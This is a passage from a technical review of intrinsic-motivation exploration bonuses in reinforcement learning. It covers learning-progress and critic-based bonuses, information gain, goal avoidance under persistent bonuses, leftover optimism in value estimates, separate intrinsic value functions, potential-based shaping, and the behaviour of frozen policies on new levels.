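Under this measure, the agent can earn a bonus by chance when the model hasn't improved. Suppose the model predicts a 0.5 chance of heads for a fair coin, and the coin lands heads. Training moves the prediction a tenth of the way towards 1, to 0.55. The squared error for that toss falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, so the agent earns a bonus of about 0.05. But the model has become slightly worse, because its average error over heads and tails has risen from 0.25 to 0.2525.

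In 2017, Pathak and colleagues knew of no computationally feasible way to measure learning progress. Hou and colleagues propose one called Learning Progress Monitoring, which they based on evidence that people monitor their own progress as they explore. It uses two networks:

1. The dynamics model predicts the next observation from the current one and the action. The method records the logarithm of its mean squared error.
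2. The error model trains on a queue of recent errors. It predicts the log error that the previous version of the dynamics model would have made.
3. The bonus is the error model's prediction minus the current log error.

If the usual error on a transition falls from 0.04 under the previous version of the model to 0.02 under the current one, the bonus is ln 0.04 − ln 0.02, or 0.69. For static, the usual error is the same under both versions, so the bonus averages zero, though chance may make it positive or negative for a single frame.

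Hou and colleagues prove that, if the noise is Gaussian and independent, the bonus is at least proportional to the information gain and is zero only when the agent has learned nothing. This is a lower bound, so it doesn't rule out a large bonus where the agent has learned little.

Each method had ten runs in a three-room maze with 2,176 reachable states. Without noise, a bonus for distance in time from earlier states reached 1,276 states, slightly more than the paper's method. The paper's method reached the most states of any method when one wall showed random pixels (1,434) and when standing still replaced the view with a random photograph (1,340). In Montezuma's Revenge, its bonus shrank as the agent ran out of things to learn, then rose sharply when the agent entered a new region after about 20 million steps.

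In the car task without noise, agents using Learning Progress Monitoring visited 76.5 per cent of the bins. Four other methods did better, the best with 91.2 per cent. With noise, Learning Progress Monitoring had the highest coverage of any method, falling only to 67.0 per cent, while the runner-up reached 61.0 per cent. Five runs do not firmly establish that lead, because Learning Progress Monitoring's results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 14.6 points.

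### Subtracting the error that will remain

Bhaskara and Wang start from the model's total error over every transition the agent has made. Ideally, the bonus for a step would be the drop in this total after the model trains on that step. Calculating that drop directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step.

Most of the terms cancel, however. Suppose the model's error on one transition is 8 when the agent makes it, then 5, 3 and 3 after later updates. The improvements are 3, 2 and 0. They add up to 5, which is simply the first error minus the last. Without discounting, the agent can therefore receive the full amount at the time of the visit:

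bonus = current error − error that will remain at the end of training

Nobody knows the remaining error in advance, so a second network, the critic, estimates it. At each step the method records the model's error, trains the model on the new transition, and measures the error again. The critic learns to predict this second error. The bonus is the first error minus the critic's estimate.

The critic's task is easier than the model's because the critic only has to learn how hard a transition is to predict. Replacing the critic's estimate with zero turns the bonus into ordinary prediction error, and replacing it with the second error itself turns the bonus into the one-update measure of progress.

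Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each cell in the left half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while each cell in the right half showed a new random pattern on every visit. For a random pattern, the lowest achievable error is about 7.07. The agent started in the right half, next to the boundary. After 35,000 steps, the experimenters measured the model's average error on the left half, over five runs per method:

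| Bonus | Final error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Curiosity-Critic, given the true noise level | 1.74 |
| Curiosity-Critic, network as critic | 1.86 |
| Curiosity-Critic, table as critic | 1.91 |
| Random network distillation on the position | 2.22 |
| No bonus, random movement | 2.35 |
| Drop in error after one update | 2.94 |
| Visit counts | 5.59 |
| Random network distillation on the pattern | 6.84 |
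| Forward-model error | 7.11 |

Random network distillation worked like a visit count and did fairly well when it was given the agent's position, but it drew the agent towards the random half when it was given the patterns. Agents with a bonus for forward-model error stopped visiting the learnable half within the first few thousand steps.

Random movement did well because the grid has no walls, so the agent often wanders into the learnable half. The poor result for visit counts is harder to explain, since neither method distinguishes learnable cells from unlearnable ones.

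The critic's estimate for random cells came within 5 per cent of the true value by step 400, long before the model had learned the fixed patterns. In the last 5,000 steps, agents with the network critic spent 71 per cent of their time in the learnable half, compared with 43 per cent for agents that moved randomly.

If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the bonus stays too high, the agent returns, and the critic gets the data it needs to correct the error. An overestimate may last longer. If the critic wrongly treats a learnable place as random, the bonus is too low and the agent may stay away, in which case the critic never gets that data. Bhaskara and Wang have tested their method only on this grid, and they left out ensembles, so it is not yet clear how the method compares on harder tasks.

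### Bonuses that fade as beliefs settle

A Bayesian agent doesn't need a separate estimate of the noise. It keeps a probability distribution over the unknown parameters θ of its environment and updates this distribution after every observation. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, study bonuses based on information gain, which is the reduction in the entropy H of these beliefs:

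information gain = H[p(θ | data)] − H[p(θ | data, new observation)]

If an agent tosses a coin with an unknown bias and starts by treating every bias as equally likely, it expects to gain about 0.28 bits of information about the bias from the first toss. After 100 tosses, half of them heads, it expects only about 0.007 bits from the next one, although the surprise per toss is still 1 bit.

Caron and colleagues prove that such bonuses converge to zero once the agent is sufficiently certain about the environment's dynamics and rewards. A bonus that persists, like E3B's, can keep diverting the policy from the task.

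Bellemare and colleagues interpreted count bonuses as information gain about which observations occur. New static on a television screen can keep changing the agent's model of which images occur, even when the agent already knows that the screen is random. The designer therefore has to choose what the agent should gain information about.

Exact beliefs are impractical for large networks, so Caron and colleagues approximate them, for example with ensembles. In principle, the members of an ensemble all come to predict the same average for a random outcome, so their disagreement disappears. Until then, noise can still distract the agent. An ensemble came second in the noisy car task, but noise cut its coverage from 91.2 to 61.0 per cent.

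### An alarm that the count bonus leaves unchecked

A bonus can lead the agent away from useful information even when the counts are exact and the agent optimizes perfectly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* proves this for a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. On the first step, the agent chooses permanently between inspecting the machine and playing with it. If it inspects, a display shows whether the alarm will ever ring, then stays blank. If it plays, the display keeps showing random digits and colours in response to the buttons, according to rules the agent already knows. The agent can hear the alarm either way.

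Inspecting gives strictly better evidence than playing. An agent that has inspected can reproduce what it would have seen by playing, because it can generate the display's random outputs itself and copy the alarm signals it has heard. An agent that has only played can only guess what the inspection would have shown, because after any number of silent steps the alarm might still ring later or never ring.

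Each observation has one of four labels, 0 to 3, and the agent gets a bonus of 1/√n the n-th time it sees a label. An agent that inspects will see label 0 on all but at most two steps, which are when the display shows the answer and when the alarm rings. Its total bonus over H steps is therefore at most 2√H + 2.

An agent that plays can keep pressing the button that produces a 2 or a 3 at random. About half its observations are 2s and 3s, and nearly all the others are 0s. Because the bonus for a label shrinks each time the label repeats, spreading observations over several labels earns more. Over H steps, playing earns a total bonus of at least 2√(2H − 4) − 4. For 64 steps, the total is at least 18.3 for playing and at most 18 for inspecting. For 10,000 steps, the bounds are 278 and 202.

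For any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximizes this bonus skips the inspection. The threshold comes from approximations in the proof, and the true one may be lower. Over an endless run, all policies tie on both the total bonus and the average bonus per step, so neither measure gives the agent a reason to inspect.

Other objectives fail on the same machine. A bonus for surprise favours playing at every discount factor between 0 and 1, because the display never becomes predictable. A bonus for empowerment, the influence the agent's actions can have on a later observation, does the same, because the buttons affect the display only in play mode. Three more objectives, including one that rewards the agent for spreading its visits evenly over states, fail in separate small environments.

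Some measures of belief change make the agent inspect the alarm but rank other actions wrongly. Suppose there are 16 equally likely worlds, described by four unknown bits. One action reveals all four bits at once, while another reveals three of them one at a time and never reveals the fourth. If the bonus is the sum of the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities, the first action gives 15/16 for the true world plus 1/16 for each of the 15 others, or 1.875 in total. The second action gives 1 for each bit, or 3 in total, even though it reveals less. Information gain ranks the two correctly, giving 4 bits for the first action and 3 for the second.

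More generally, if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability, any strict improvement in exploration increases the total undiscounted information gain. The same is true of a bonus based on squared changes in the agent's probabilities.

The alarm falls outside this guarantee because it has infinitely many possible delays. With any finite horizon or any discount factor below 1, information gain still favours inspecting. But over an infinite horizon without discounting, every policy gains 2 bits in total, because the alarm eventually rings.

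The paper also constructs a score that directly measures how well an agent's history could substitute for other possible histories. This score rises with every strict improvement in any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. A simplified version had a lower error than the squared-change bonus on 18 of 22 small planning problems, but showed no such advantage in an earlier benchmark.

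A designer wants the agent to find information that will help it earn extrinsic reward. Unfamiliarity, surprise and changes in belief are only proxies for this. In the alarm environment, the count bonus works as specified, but the policy that maximizes it misses the one observation that matters. Even exact information gain measures how much the agent learns, regardless of whether the knowledge is useful. If a television had a thousand channels, each showing a different fixed picture, the agent could learn something from every channel without finding the exit.

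## What is left when the bonus ends but training continues

A bonus that never fades can distract an agent on its way to the goal, and it can also give the agent a reason not to finish. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while every other step gives a bonus b. With γ = 0.99, an agent that never finishes gets a discounted return of b/(1 − γ), or 100b. If b exceeds 0.01, an agent one step from the goal therefore gets a higher return by never finishing.

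The distance to the goal doesn't change this threshold. An agent that reaches the goal in T steps collects the same bonuses on the way as one that never finishes. After that, the first agent receives 1 and the second collects further bonuses worth 100b, both discounted equally. *Goal Hijacking*, an undated essay on this problem, points out that a large enough goal reward would always outweigh the bonuses, because their total cannot exceed the largest bonus per step divided by 1 − γ. If that largest bonus is 0.05, the goal reward has to be more than 5.

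A fading bonus solves the problem only in time. Waiting one more step next to the goal costs the agent 0.01, because a reward of 1 is worth 0.99 a step later. The agent therefore waits as long as the next bonus is larger than 0.01. A bonus of 0.1/√N falls to that level at the hundredth visit, but a bonus of 1/√N takes 10,000 visits. If the agent can spread those visits over 50 states next to the goal, it may put off finishing for half a million steps. (If the bonus return continues into the next episode, as in random network distillation, finishing does not cost the agent its later bonuses.)

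In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) saw agents avoid the goal in Mountain Car, the earlier task of driving a car up a hill. The agent loses 1 point at every step, and the episode ends when the car reaches the goal flag or after 200 steps. The experimenters added a reward for the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley. Although this reward is not a novelty bonus, the agent also receives it at every step. It helped the agents get further uphill early in training, but they later learned to stay away from the flag and keep collecting the extra reward.

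### Where the bonus persists

Switching off the bonus changes only the rewards the agent receives from then on. Agents such as DQN also keep training on past experience stored in a replay buffer. If the designer added the bonus to each reward before storing it, the agent keeps training on old bonuses until new experience has replaced them. For a buffer of a million steps, that takes a million new steps. Storing the bonus separately from the reward avoids this, because the designer can then leave the bonus out when the agent trains on old steps. PPO trains only on recent experience and then discards it, so it has no old bonuses to replay.

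The bonus's effect is harder to remove from value estimates. Caron and colleagues note that these estimates are biased with respect to the task while the bonus lasts. Removing the bonus does not reset them. Leftover optimism is the part of an estimate that came from the bonus and remains after the bonus has shrunk or ended.

In agents that learn a policy directly, the bonus has also changed the policy's weights. Suppose the bonus taught a PPO agent to look into a side room on its way to the exit, and the detour doesn't affect its task reward. Once the value estimates are accurate again, the returns match them on average, so training doesn't discourage the detour. If the detour delays the reward, discounting discourages it, but sometimes only weakly. With γ = 0.999, a ten-step detour reduces the discounted reward by about 1 per cent.

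### How fast leftover optimism fades

Suppose an estimate is 1.5 too high when the bonus ends, and every later update has a correct target. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update removes a tenth of the remaining excess, so 1.5 × 0.9ⁿ is left after n updates. The excess falls below 0.15 at the 22nd update.

A value in a table stays the same until it is updated. If the agent visits a state once every thousand episodes, those 22 updates take 22,000 episodes. Q-learning also needs repeated visits, since it is guaranteed to reach the correct values only if the agent visits every state-action pair infinitely often, as Yuan notes.

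A greedy agent corrects the most harmful errors first, because it chooses the action with the highest estimate. Suppose one action is worth 1.0 and the agent knows it. Another is worth 0.5, but leftover optimism raises its estimate to 2.0. The agent takes the worse action 11 times, losing 0.5 each time, until its estimate has fallen to 0.97. Then it switches to the better action. The worse action's estimate stays 0.47 too high, but this does no harm as long as the better action keeps its value. If the better action's value later fell to 0.9, the agent would try the worse one again.

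The targets are rarely correct in practice, because an update uses the estimate for the next state, which may be inflated too. Suppose an agent walks back and forth between two cells that earn no reward, and both estimates are 1.5 too high. With γ = 0.99, each cell's target is 0.99 × 1.5 = 1.485, so one update lowers its estimate by only 0.0015. If both cells update together, the excess shrinks by a thousandth each time:

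| Updates of each state | Excess with a correct target | Excess with an equally inflated neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1.49 |
| 22 | 0.148 | 1.47 |
| 100 | below 0.0001 | 1.36 |
| 2,302 | practically 0 | 0.15 |

The inflated pair needs about a hundred times as many updates. Correction is fastest at the end of an episode, where the target is the reward alone, and it spreads backward from there the same way the estimates did.

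With shared weights, correcting the estimate at one state can push the estimates at others below their true values, as in the earlier network with one weight and one bias. A greedy agent may then avoid those states, so these underestimates may do more lasting harm than the leftover optimism did.

### Keeping the bonus in a separate value

In *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, Morere and Ramos (2020) object that a bonus added to the reward "persists in the estimate of Q". As a result, agents explore too much and may get stuck moving between neighbouring states. Lowering the bonus's weight doesn't undo what the agent has already learned, because the weight affects only later rewards.

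They therefore learn two values from the same experience. Q predicts the task's reward, and U predicts the bonus. Each has its own updates, and the agent takes the action with the highest

Q(s, a) + κ U(s, a)

where κ sets how much the agent explores. Suppose a known route has Q = 0.6 and U = 0.1, and a new one has Q = 0.4 and U = 0.9. With κ = 0.5, the totals are 0.65 and 0.85, so the agent takes the new route. If the designer sets κ to zero, the agent takes the known route on its very next step, without any retraining.

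Morere and Ramos tested this on Cliff Walking, a small grid with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for falling off a cliff. Instead of getting a bonus for novelty, agents lost 1 point each time they took an action they had already tried in that state. Some agents had this penalty added to their reward, while others learned it separately as U. After 30 episodes, Morere and Ramos stopped both exploration and learning. Over 100 runs, the agents with a separate U continued to do well, while the returns of the others dropped sharply.

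Because learning had also stopped, this test shows how much of the bonus was in Q at that moment, but not how long further training would have taken to remove it. In another test, the experimenters stopped exploration after 20 episodes and resumed it 10 episodes later, and both groups then improved at a similar rate.

In the other task, a taxi had to pick up a passenger on a 5 × 5 grid and drop them off at the right place. Exploration stopped once an agent had scored above 0.1 in five test episodes in a row. Each method reached this target in nine of ten runs, after an average of 111 episodes with a separate U and 242 with the bonus in the reward. Afterwards, agents with a separate U averaged 0.08, while the others averaged −33.26, with large differences between runs.

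The bonus still affects a separate Q, because Q's updates assume that the agent will keep choosing actions by Q + κU. Q therefore predicts the task reward of an agent that is still exploring. If that agent would leave to explore after the next step, Q is lower than it should be for an agent that has stopped exploring. Only further training with κ at zero corrects this.

### One set of values for each bonus weight

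Some bonuses are designed to last. *Never Give Up* (Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) multiplies an episodic bonus by a factor based on random network distillation, kept between 1 and 5. When everything is familiar, the factor settles near 1 and the episodic bonus remains. Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues write that the resulting behaviour "cannot be easily turned off", because the value function contains it.

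Never Give Up trains one network for several bonus weights at once, including zero. The network takes the weight β as an input and outputs Q(s, a, β), the value of an action to an agent whose reward is the task's reward plus β times the bonus. To stop exploring, the agent acts greedily on Q(s, a, 0), whose targets have never included a bonus. These values also assume a policy that doesn't explore, which avoids the remaining problem with a single separate Q. The network still learns them from the experience that the exploring policies collect. The agents scored 8,400 on average in Pitfall!, where no earlier method had scored above zero without human demonstrations or hand-made features.

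A single network had trouble learning all these values when the bonus and the task's reward differed greatly in size or frequency. *Agent57* (Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses two networks with separate weights, one for the task's reward and one for the bonus, and adds their outputs as Q = Q_E + βQ_I. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) explains that this keeps the training updates for one reward from interfering with those for the other, which can help when the bonus is a poor match for the task.

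Agent57 has 32 policies, each with its own bonus weight and discount factor. At the start of every episode, it chooses one using a bandit algorithm that favors policies with high recent task scores, so a bonus weight that has stopped helping gets fewer episodes. The earlier agent Never Give Up gave every policy an equal share of episodes, and it did about as well as random play in the game Surround. Agent57 was the first deep reinforcement learning agent to beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the usual test set.

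Both agents keep the bonus throughout training. Their results show that a network can learn a policy trained without the bonus alongside policies that explore, but they don't show how a single policy recovers after its bonus ends.

### Letting the task overrule the bonus

In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) adjust the weight of the bonus during training according to whether it reduces the agent's task reward. They illustrate the problem with a grid whose goal, at the top, gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends there. Red dots appear at new random positions in a bottom corridor in each episode, so the bonus from random network distillation never runs out there. Agents with this bonus earned less task reward than agents without one.

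Ideally, a policy trained with the bonus would earn as much task reward as the best possible policy. Nobody knows how much that is, so their algorithm, EIPO, trains a second policy on the task's reward alone and uses it for comparison. The mixed policy maximizes

(1 + α) × task reward + bonus

α rises when the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task-only policy and falls when it earns more. The task reward counts once at α = 0 and five times at α = 4. The two policies learn from each other's experience, which works only if they behave similarly.

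In the grid, α fell for about the first half million steps, while the agent searched for the goal, and rose after about a million, once it had found the reward. EIPO did better there than agents with a fixed bonus and slightly better than agents with no bonus.

Chen and colleagues then tested EIPO on 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game. They estimated how likely each method was to outscore plain PPO. The probability was 0.65 for EIPO and 0.49, no better than chance, for random network distillation with a fixed weight. EIPO also had a 0.59 probability of outscoring a bonus that faded on a fixed schedule. The fading bonus did better than the fixed one, which supports reducing the bonus over time, but no single schedule suits every game. In most games α rose during training, but in Carnival it fell late, just as the score jumped.

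EIPO's benefit is less certain where exploration is hard. In the games where random network distillation beat plain PPO, EIPO's average score was 436 times PPO's, compared with 385 times for the original bonus, and the confidence intervals overlapped almost entirely. EIPO's gains were also less consistent when it used the curiosity module's bonus.

### Bonuses that cannot change the best policy

A designer can also choose an extra reward that leaves the best policy unchanged even while the reward is active. Potential-based shaping, the earlier fix for the ball-touching agent, does this by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move. Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent passes through three states with potentials of 0, 1 and 2. The two moves earn 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Their discounted total is 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.62, which equals the last potential discounted over two steps,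 0.81 × 2, minus the first potential, 0. Over an endless run, the discounted last potential shrinks to zero if the potentials are bounded. Only the negative of the first potential remains, so every policy earns the same total extra reward from a given starting state.

This kind of shaping also causes less trouble when it ends. Once the agent has learned the shaped values correctly, they differ from the true values by Φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. The agent therefore still ranks its actions correctly at the moment the extra reward stops.

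Novelty doesn't fit this formula, because it depends on everything the agent has seen and not only on where it is now. Lidayan and colleagues extend the formula by treating the agent's position and its whole history as one combined state. They split the value of such a state into two parts:

- The value of opportunity is what the position would be worth to an agent with only its initial beliefs.
- The value of information is how much the history adds to that.

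Suppose a prize of 1 is behind one of two doors, and the agent can open only one. For an agent that doesn't know where the prize is, standing at the doors is worth 0.5, the value of opportunity. An agent that has seen where the prize is can expect 1, so its information is worth another 0.5. Watching a noisy television makes the agent's history longer but adds no value.

The extended formula gives an extra reward of γΦ(h′) − Φ(h), where h is the history so far and h′ is the history after the next step. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on 100 levers, only one of which produces a reward. They set γ to 0.9 and Φ to the number of different levers the agent had tried. Once the agent has tried k levers, pulling a new one adds 0.9(k + 1) − k and pulling an old one adds 0.9k − k, so a new lever always adds 0.9 more. After the agent has tried all 100, every pull adds −10, so the extra reward no longer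 affects its choice.

DQN agents with this extra reward tried more levers than agents without it, and they still learned to pull the rewarded lever every time. When the experimenters instead gave a bonus for varied pulls, the agents kept switching between the rewarded lever and others.

The strongest proof concerns meta-learning, in which an outer training process improves the learning algorithm. The algorithm is scored by its reward over a whole lifetime, including time spent exploring. Lidayan and colleagues prove that extra reward based on a potential over histories never changes which learning algorithm is best, and that no other form of extra reward guarantees this in every environment.

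One experiment tested potential-based reward shaping with pairs of slot machines that pay out with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. The agent has ten pulls and doesn't know which machine is better. Early in training, agents switched machines too often, so the experimenters set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever machine had paid out first. Agents then found good strategies sooner and still reached the best one. When the experimenters gave this number directly as a reward, agents learned to stay with the first machine to pay out, even if it was the worse one.

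In ordinary reinforcement learning, the history continues from one episode to the next, but each policy is judged by its return in a single episode. The extra reward then leaves a final term in that return, the discounted potential at the end of the episode, which depends on the policy. Lidayan and colleagues therefore require a potential that has an upper limit and never falls during training, such as the number of levers tried. Such a potential eventually stops rising by more than a small amount ε. They prove that, after some point in training, any policy that maximizes the shaped reward is less than ε worse than the best policy for the task. The proof doesn't establish when that point comes or whether a deep network will find such a policy.

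The proof also assumes that all episodes have the same length. With the constant −10 per lever pull, an agent that could end the episode early would avoid further penalties, so the extra reward would favour finishing quickly. When an episode ends early, the designer has to add all the remaining extra reward at the last step.

In Mountain Car, basing the extra reward on a potential stopped agents from avoiding the flag, but whether it helped them learn depended on the choice of potential. Using the car's current distance from the bottom of the valley didn't help. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the car loses extra reward whenever it rolls back, which it must do to build up speed. When they instead used the furthest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, agents learned to reach the flag sooner than without extra reward.

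### What further training erases

In a network, training on some states can also erase useful behaviour that the agent learned in others while the bonus was active.

Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, study this in networks that already had some skills and then trained on a new task. They divide the task's states into close ones, which the agent meets from the start, and far ones, which it reaches only after mastering the close ones. While the agent trains on close states, the shared weights change and its skills in the far states deteriorate, so it may have to relearn those skills when it reaches the far states.

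In one experiment, a simulated robot arm had to hammer in a nail, push an object, pull out a bolt and push an object around a wall, in that order. The network controlling the arm could already complete the last two stages. With ordinary further training, it did no better than a network that started from scratch. When the experimenters also trained it to keep imitating its old behaviour in a stored set of states, it completed all four stages 80 per cent of the time.

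In another experiment, agents first trained on Montezuma's Revenge from the seventh room onwards, then played the whole game with a bonus from random network distillation. Agents that kept imitating their old behaviour began to do better than the others after about 20 million steps, when they started reaching that room. In the dungeon game NetHack, ordinary further training left a network worse than when it started. A similar method, which kept the policy close to the old one in the states it was currently visiting, raised the score from about 5,000 to over 10,000 points.

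None of these networks had learned from a bonus that later ended, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether exploration persists. But if a network can forget how to pull out a bolt while it learns to hammer, it could also lose a habit of searching distant rooms while it trains near the start. Training on almost no reward can also make a policy worse, as happened to a Mario agent after its bonus had nearly vanished.

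Wołczyk and colleagues applied their methods to the policy but not to the network that estimates values. A designer who wants an agent to keep searching after the bonus ends could try the same approach, preserving the policy's behaviour while the task's reward corrects the inflated values.

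## What exploratory behaviour survives in a frozen policy

A frozen policy is one whose weights are no longer updated. If training stops when the bonus ends, the agent keeps what the bonus taught it, without further correction. If it still explores a new environment where novelty earns no reward, it must do so because of what it learned earlier. What it could have learned depends first on whether the policy has a memory.

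### What an agent without memory can learn

A policy without memory chooses each action from the current observation alone. A room usually looks the same on the fifth visit as on the first, so once the policy is frozen, it chooses among the room's doors with the same probabilities each time. During training, a counter or a prediction network tracked what was unfamiliar, but the policy normally received only the resulting reward, not the count or the prediction error. It could therefore learn which doors used to lead to a bonus, but not to prefer whichever door it hasn't tried yet.

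An agent that can't remember where it has been explores best by acting at random. Suppose it starts in a hall with two doors, each leading to a dead-end room, and has time for two trips. Its best strategy is to toss a fair coin before each trip, and half the time it will enter the same room twice. An agent that remembers its first trip can see both rooms every time. With eight rooms and eight trips, the agent without memory sees 5.25 different rooms on average, while the agent with memory can see all eight.

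This difference disappears if the experimenter pools many episodes. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its visits, and for two rooms it ranges from 0 bits (always the same room) to 1 bit (an even split). The coin-tossing agent scores 1 bit over many episodes, but within a single episode it scores 0 or 1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.5. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) proves that a deterministic policy that uses its history can maximize the expected entropy of a single episode, while policies that see only the current state generally can't. It also proves that finding the best history-based policy is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method that always finds it.

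Designers usually clear a policy's memory at the start of each episode. A frozen policy can then track what is new within the episode, but not what is new compared with everything it met in training. Sometimes the environment can replace memory. If the agent digs tunnels through dirt, for example, the tunnels in its image observations show where it has been.

### A detour that costs reward

A frozen agent with memory can cover a lot of ground without having learned a drive for novelty. It may have memorized routes that earned a bonus in training, or it may have movement skills that are useful anywhere, such as opening doors and getting out of corners. It has a learned drive for novelty only if it picks the less familiar of two options because that option is less familiar.

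Agents with memory can still memorize routes. Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, trained agents with memory on 128 mazes where they could see their own position but not the walls or the goal. The agents got a reward for reaching the goal and no novelty bonus. They solved 85 per cent of the training mazes, but on new mazes they did about as well as a random policy. They had used their memory to work out which training maze they were in, then followed the route for that maze.

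New levels can therefore expose memorized routes. To separate general skill from novelty-seeking, an experimenter also has to make exploring reduce the agent's return. Suppose an agent trains on a task with a novelty bonus, and the experimenter then removes the bonus and freezes the weights. In a new level, the goal is visible 20 steps away. On the way, the agent passes a door to a room it has not entered, and looking inside would add ten steps. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1, the discounted return is 0.82 for going straight to the goal and 0.74 for taking the detour.

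| Situation (frozen weights, no bonus) | Memorized routes | General skill | Novelty sought as such |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training level, no task | covers ground | covers ground | covers ground |
| New level, no task | gets stuck | covers ground | covers ground |
| New level, costly detour to an unvisited room | no consistent choice | goes straight to the goal | takes the detour if it is short enough |
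| Same detour, room already visited | no consistent choice | goes straight to the goal | goes straight to the goal |

For this test, the agent must have had ample evidence in training that such rooms never contain anything useful. Otherwise, looking inside might be a worthwhile search for reward. The last row of the table is a check for mere habit, since an agent that habitually enters side rooms would go in again. The experimenter also needs a comparison agent that learned the same task without a bonus. If that agent takes the detour too, the bonus is not the cause. The experimenter can vary the length of the detour to measure how much reward the agent gives up for a new room.

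An agent must also have learned to pursue the task's reward. If it never trained on the task, it gives up nothing it was trained to value by taking the detour.

### Mario on unfamiliar levels

Pathak and colleagues tested their Mario agents on new levels in 2017. The agents had trained on the first level with the bonus from the curiosity module and no reward from the game, and they covered an average distance of 711 there. The experimenters then ran the same policy unchanged on two later levels. For comparison, they also gave it further training with the bonus on each new level, and trained other agents on those levels from scratch:

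| Training | Distance on Level 2 | Distance on Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 only, run unchanged | 31.9 | 319.3 |
| Level 1, then 1.5 million iterations on the new level | 466 | 97.5 |
| New level only, 1.5 million iterations | 399.7 | 11.8 |
| New level only, longer training | 455.5 (3.5 million) | 42.2 (5 million) |

On Level 3, the frozen policy got about 27 times as far as an agent that had trained there for 1.5 million iterations. Half of its attempts passed a distance of 200, 8 per cent passed 400 and none passed 600. On Level 2 it hardly moved. Pathak and colleagues suggest this is because Level 2 is set at night, while Levels 1 and 3 are set in daylight. After further training on Level 2, more of its attempts passed 600 than those of an agent trained there from scratch for 1.5 million iterations (43 against 15 per cent), but fewer passed 200 (64 against 88 per cent).

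Further training on Level 3 made the policy worse. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent could not get past a hard point in the level. It was already familiar with everything before that point, so it received almost no bonus, and updates based on almost no reward slowly degraded the policy. They loosely compare this to boredom. A frozen policy can't degrade this way because it is no longer updated.

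Level 3 has different structures and enemies from Level 1, so a memorized sequence of key presses is unlikely to explain the result there. General skill is enough to explain it, though, because new ground in Mario lies to the right, and an agent that runs right and jumps over obstacles covers as much of it as one that seeks novelty. The failure on Level 2, where everything was unfamiliar and the agent barely moved, doesn't rule out a drive for novelty, because the agent may not have been able to make sense of the dark screen.

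In their larger 2018 study, Burda and colleagues also moved Mario agents from the first level to the next two, but they always continued training with the curiosity bonus, so their results show how much of a head start the earlier training gave. When the bonus used features from an inverse model, the earlier training helped on both levels, though less on the third. With random features, it helped only on the second. They also attribute the weaker transfer to a change from day to night, but they describe the third level as the dark one, while the earlier paper describes the second as dark. This makes the explanation based on colour less secure.

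Pathak and colleagues found a similar advantage in Doom. Agents that first explored one map with the bonus as their only reward later learned to find the vest on another map, with different textures, faster than agents that started from scratch. Neither study compared these agents with agents first trained on an ordinary task reward, so it is unclear how much of the advantage came from curiosity and how much from practice at moving around.

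### Frozen explorers in new mazes

Zisselman and colleagues compared agents trained only on a game's reward with agents trained only to maximize the entropy of the states they visited in an episode. They used Procgen, a set of 16 games in which a program generates the levels. The agents trained on 200 levels of a game and were then tested on new ones without further learning. At each training step, the entropy-trained agents received a bonus that grew with the difference between the current image and the most similar earlier ones from the same episode. Because this bonus reset every episode, it did not fade during training.

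The generalization gap is the percentage of the training score that an agent loses on new levels. The averages are over four runs:

| Game | Gap for exploration policies | Gap for reward-trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

The exploration policies had the smaller gap in every Procgen game except Ninja. Zisselman and colleagues suggest that a reward-trained agent can memorize one behaviour for each level, while exploration is more varied and so harder to memorize.

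The 1.7 per cent figure is less certain than it looks. When the experimenters varied which earlier image they used for comparison, the gap in Maze ranged from 7.7 to 19.7 per cent, still well below 38.8 per cent. The setting they used in all games gave 7.7 per cent. The two columns are percentages of different rewards, so their ratio means little.

The exploration policies also had a memory, which the reward-trained agents lacked. This did not disadvantage the reward-trained agents, because adding memory made them worse in Maze and Jumper, where they overfitted to the training levels. Exploration policies without memory did clearly worse in Maze, as expected from the argument about the hall and its two doors. In Miner, memory made no significant difference with 200 training levels, probably because the agent digs through dirt, so the picture already shows where it has been.

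In Maze, exploration policies with memory earned over 90 per cent of the exploration reward of a hand-written explorer, and covered the whole maze in 70 per cent of cases. The hand-written explorer follows the wall on its right, turning right where it can, going straight where it can't, and turning left when something blocks the way. An agent following this rule needs to know which way it is heading, which it can infer from its last move, but it doesn't need to track novelty or remember which cells it has visited. Nearly complete coverage of an unseen maze could therefore come from general skill alone.

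The exploration policies also learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ends the episode and therefore the bonus. Zisselman and colleagues show an example in which the agent visits every reachable cell except the goal. These agents had never received a reward for reaching the goal, so avoiding it doesn't show that they would give up something they had learned to value for the sake of novelty.

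### When the designer decides when to explore

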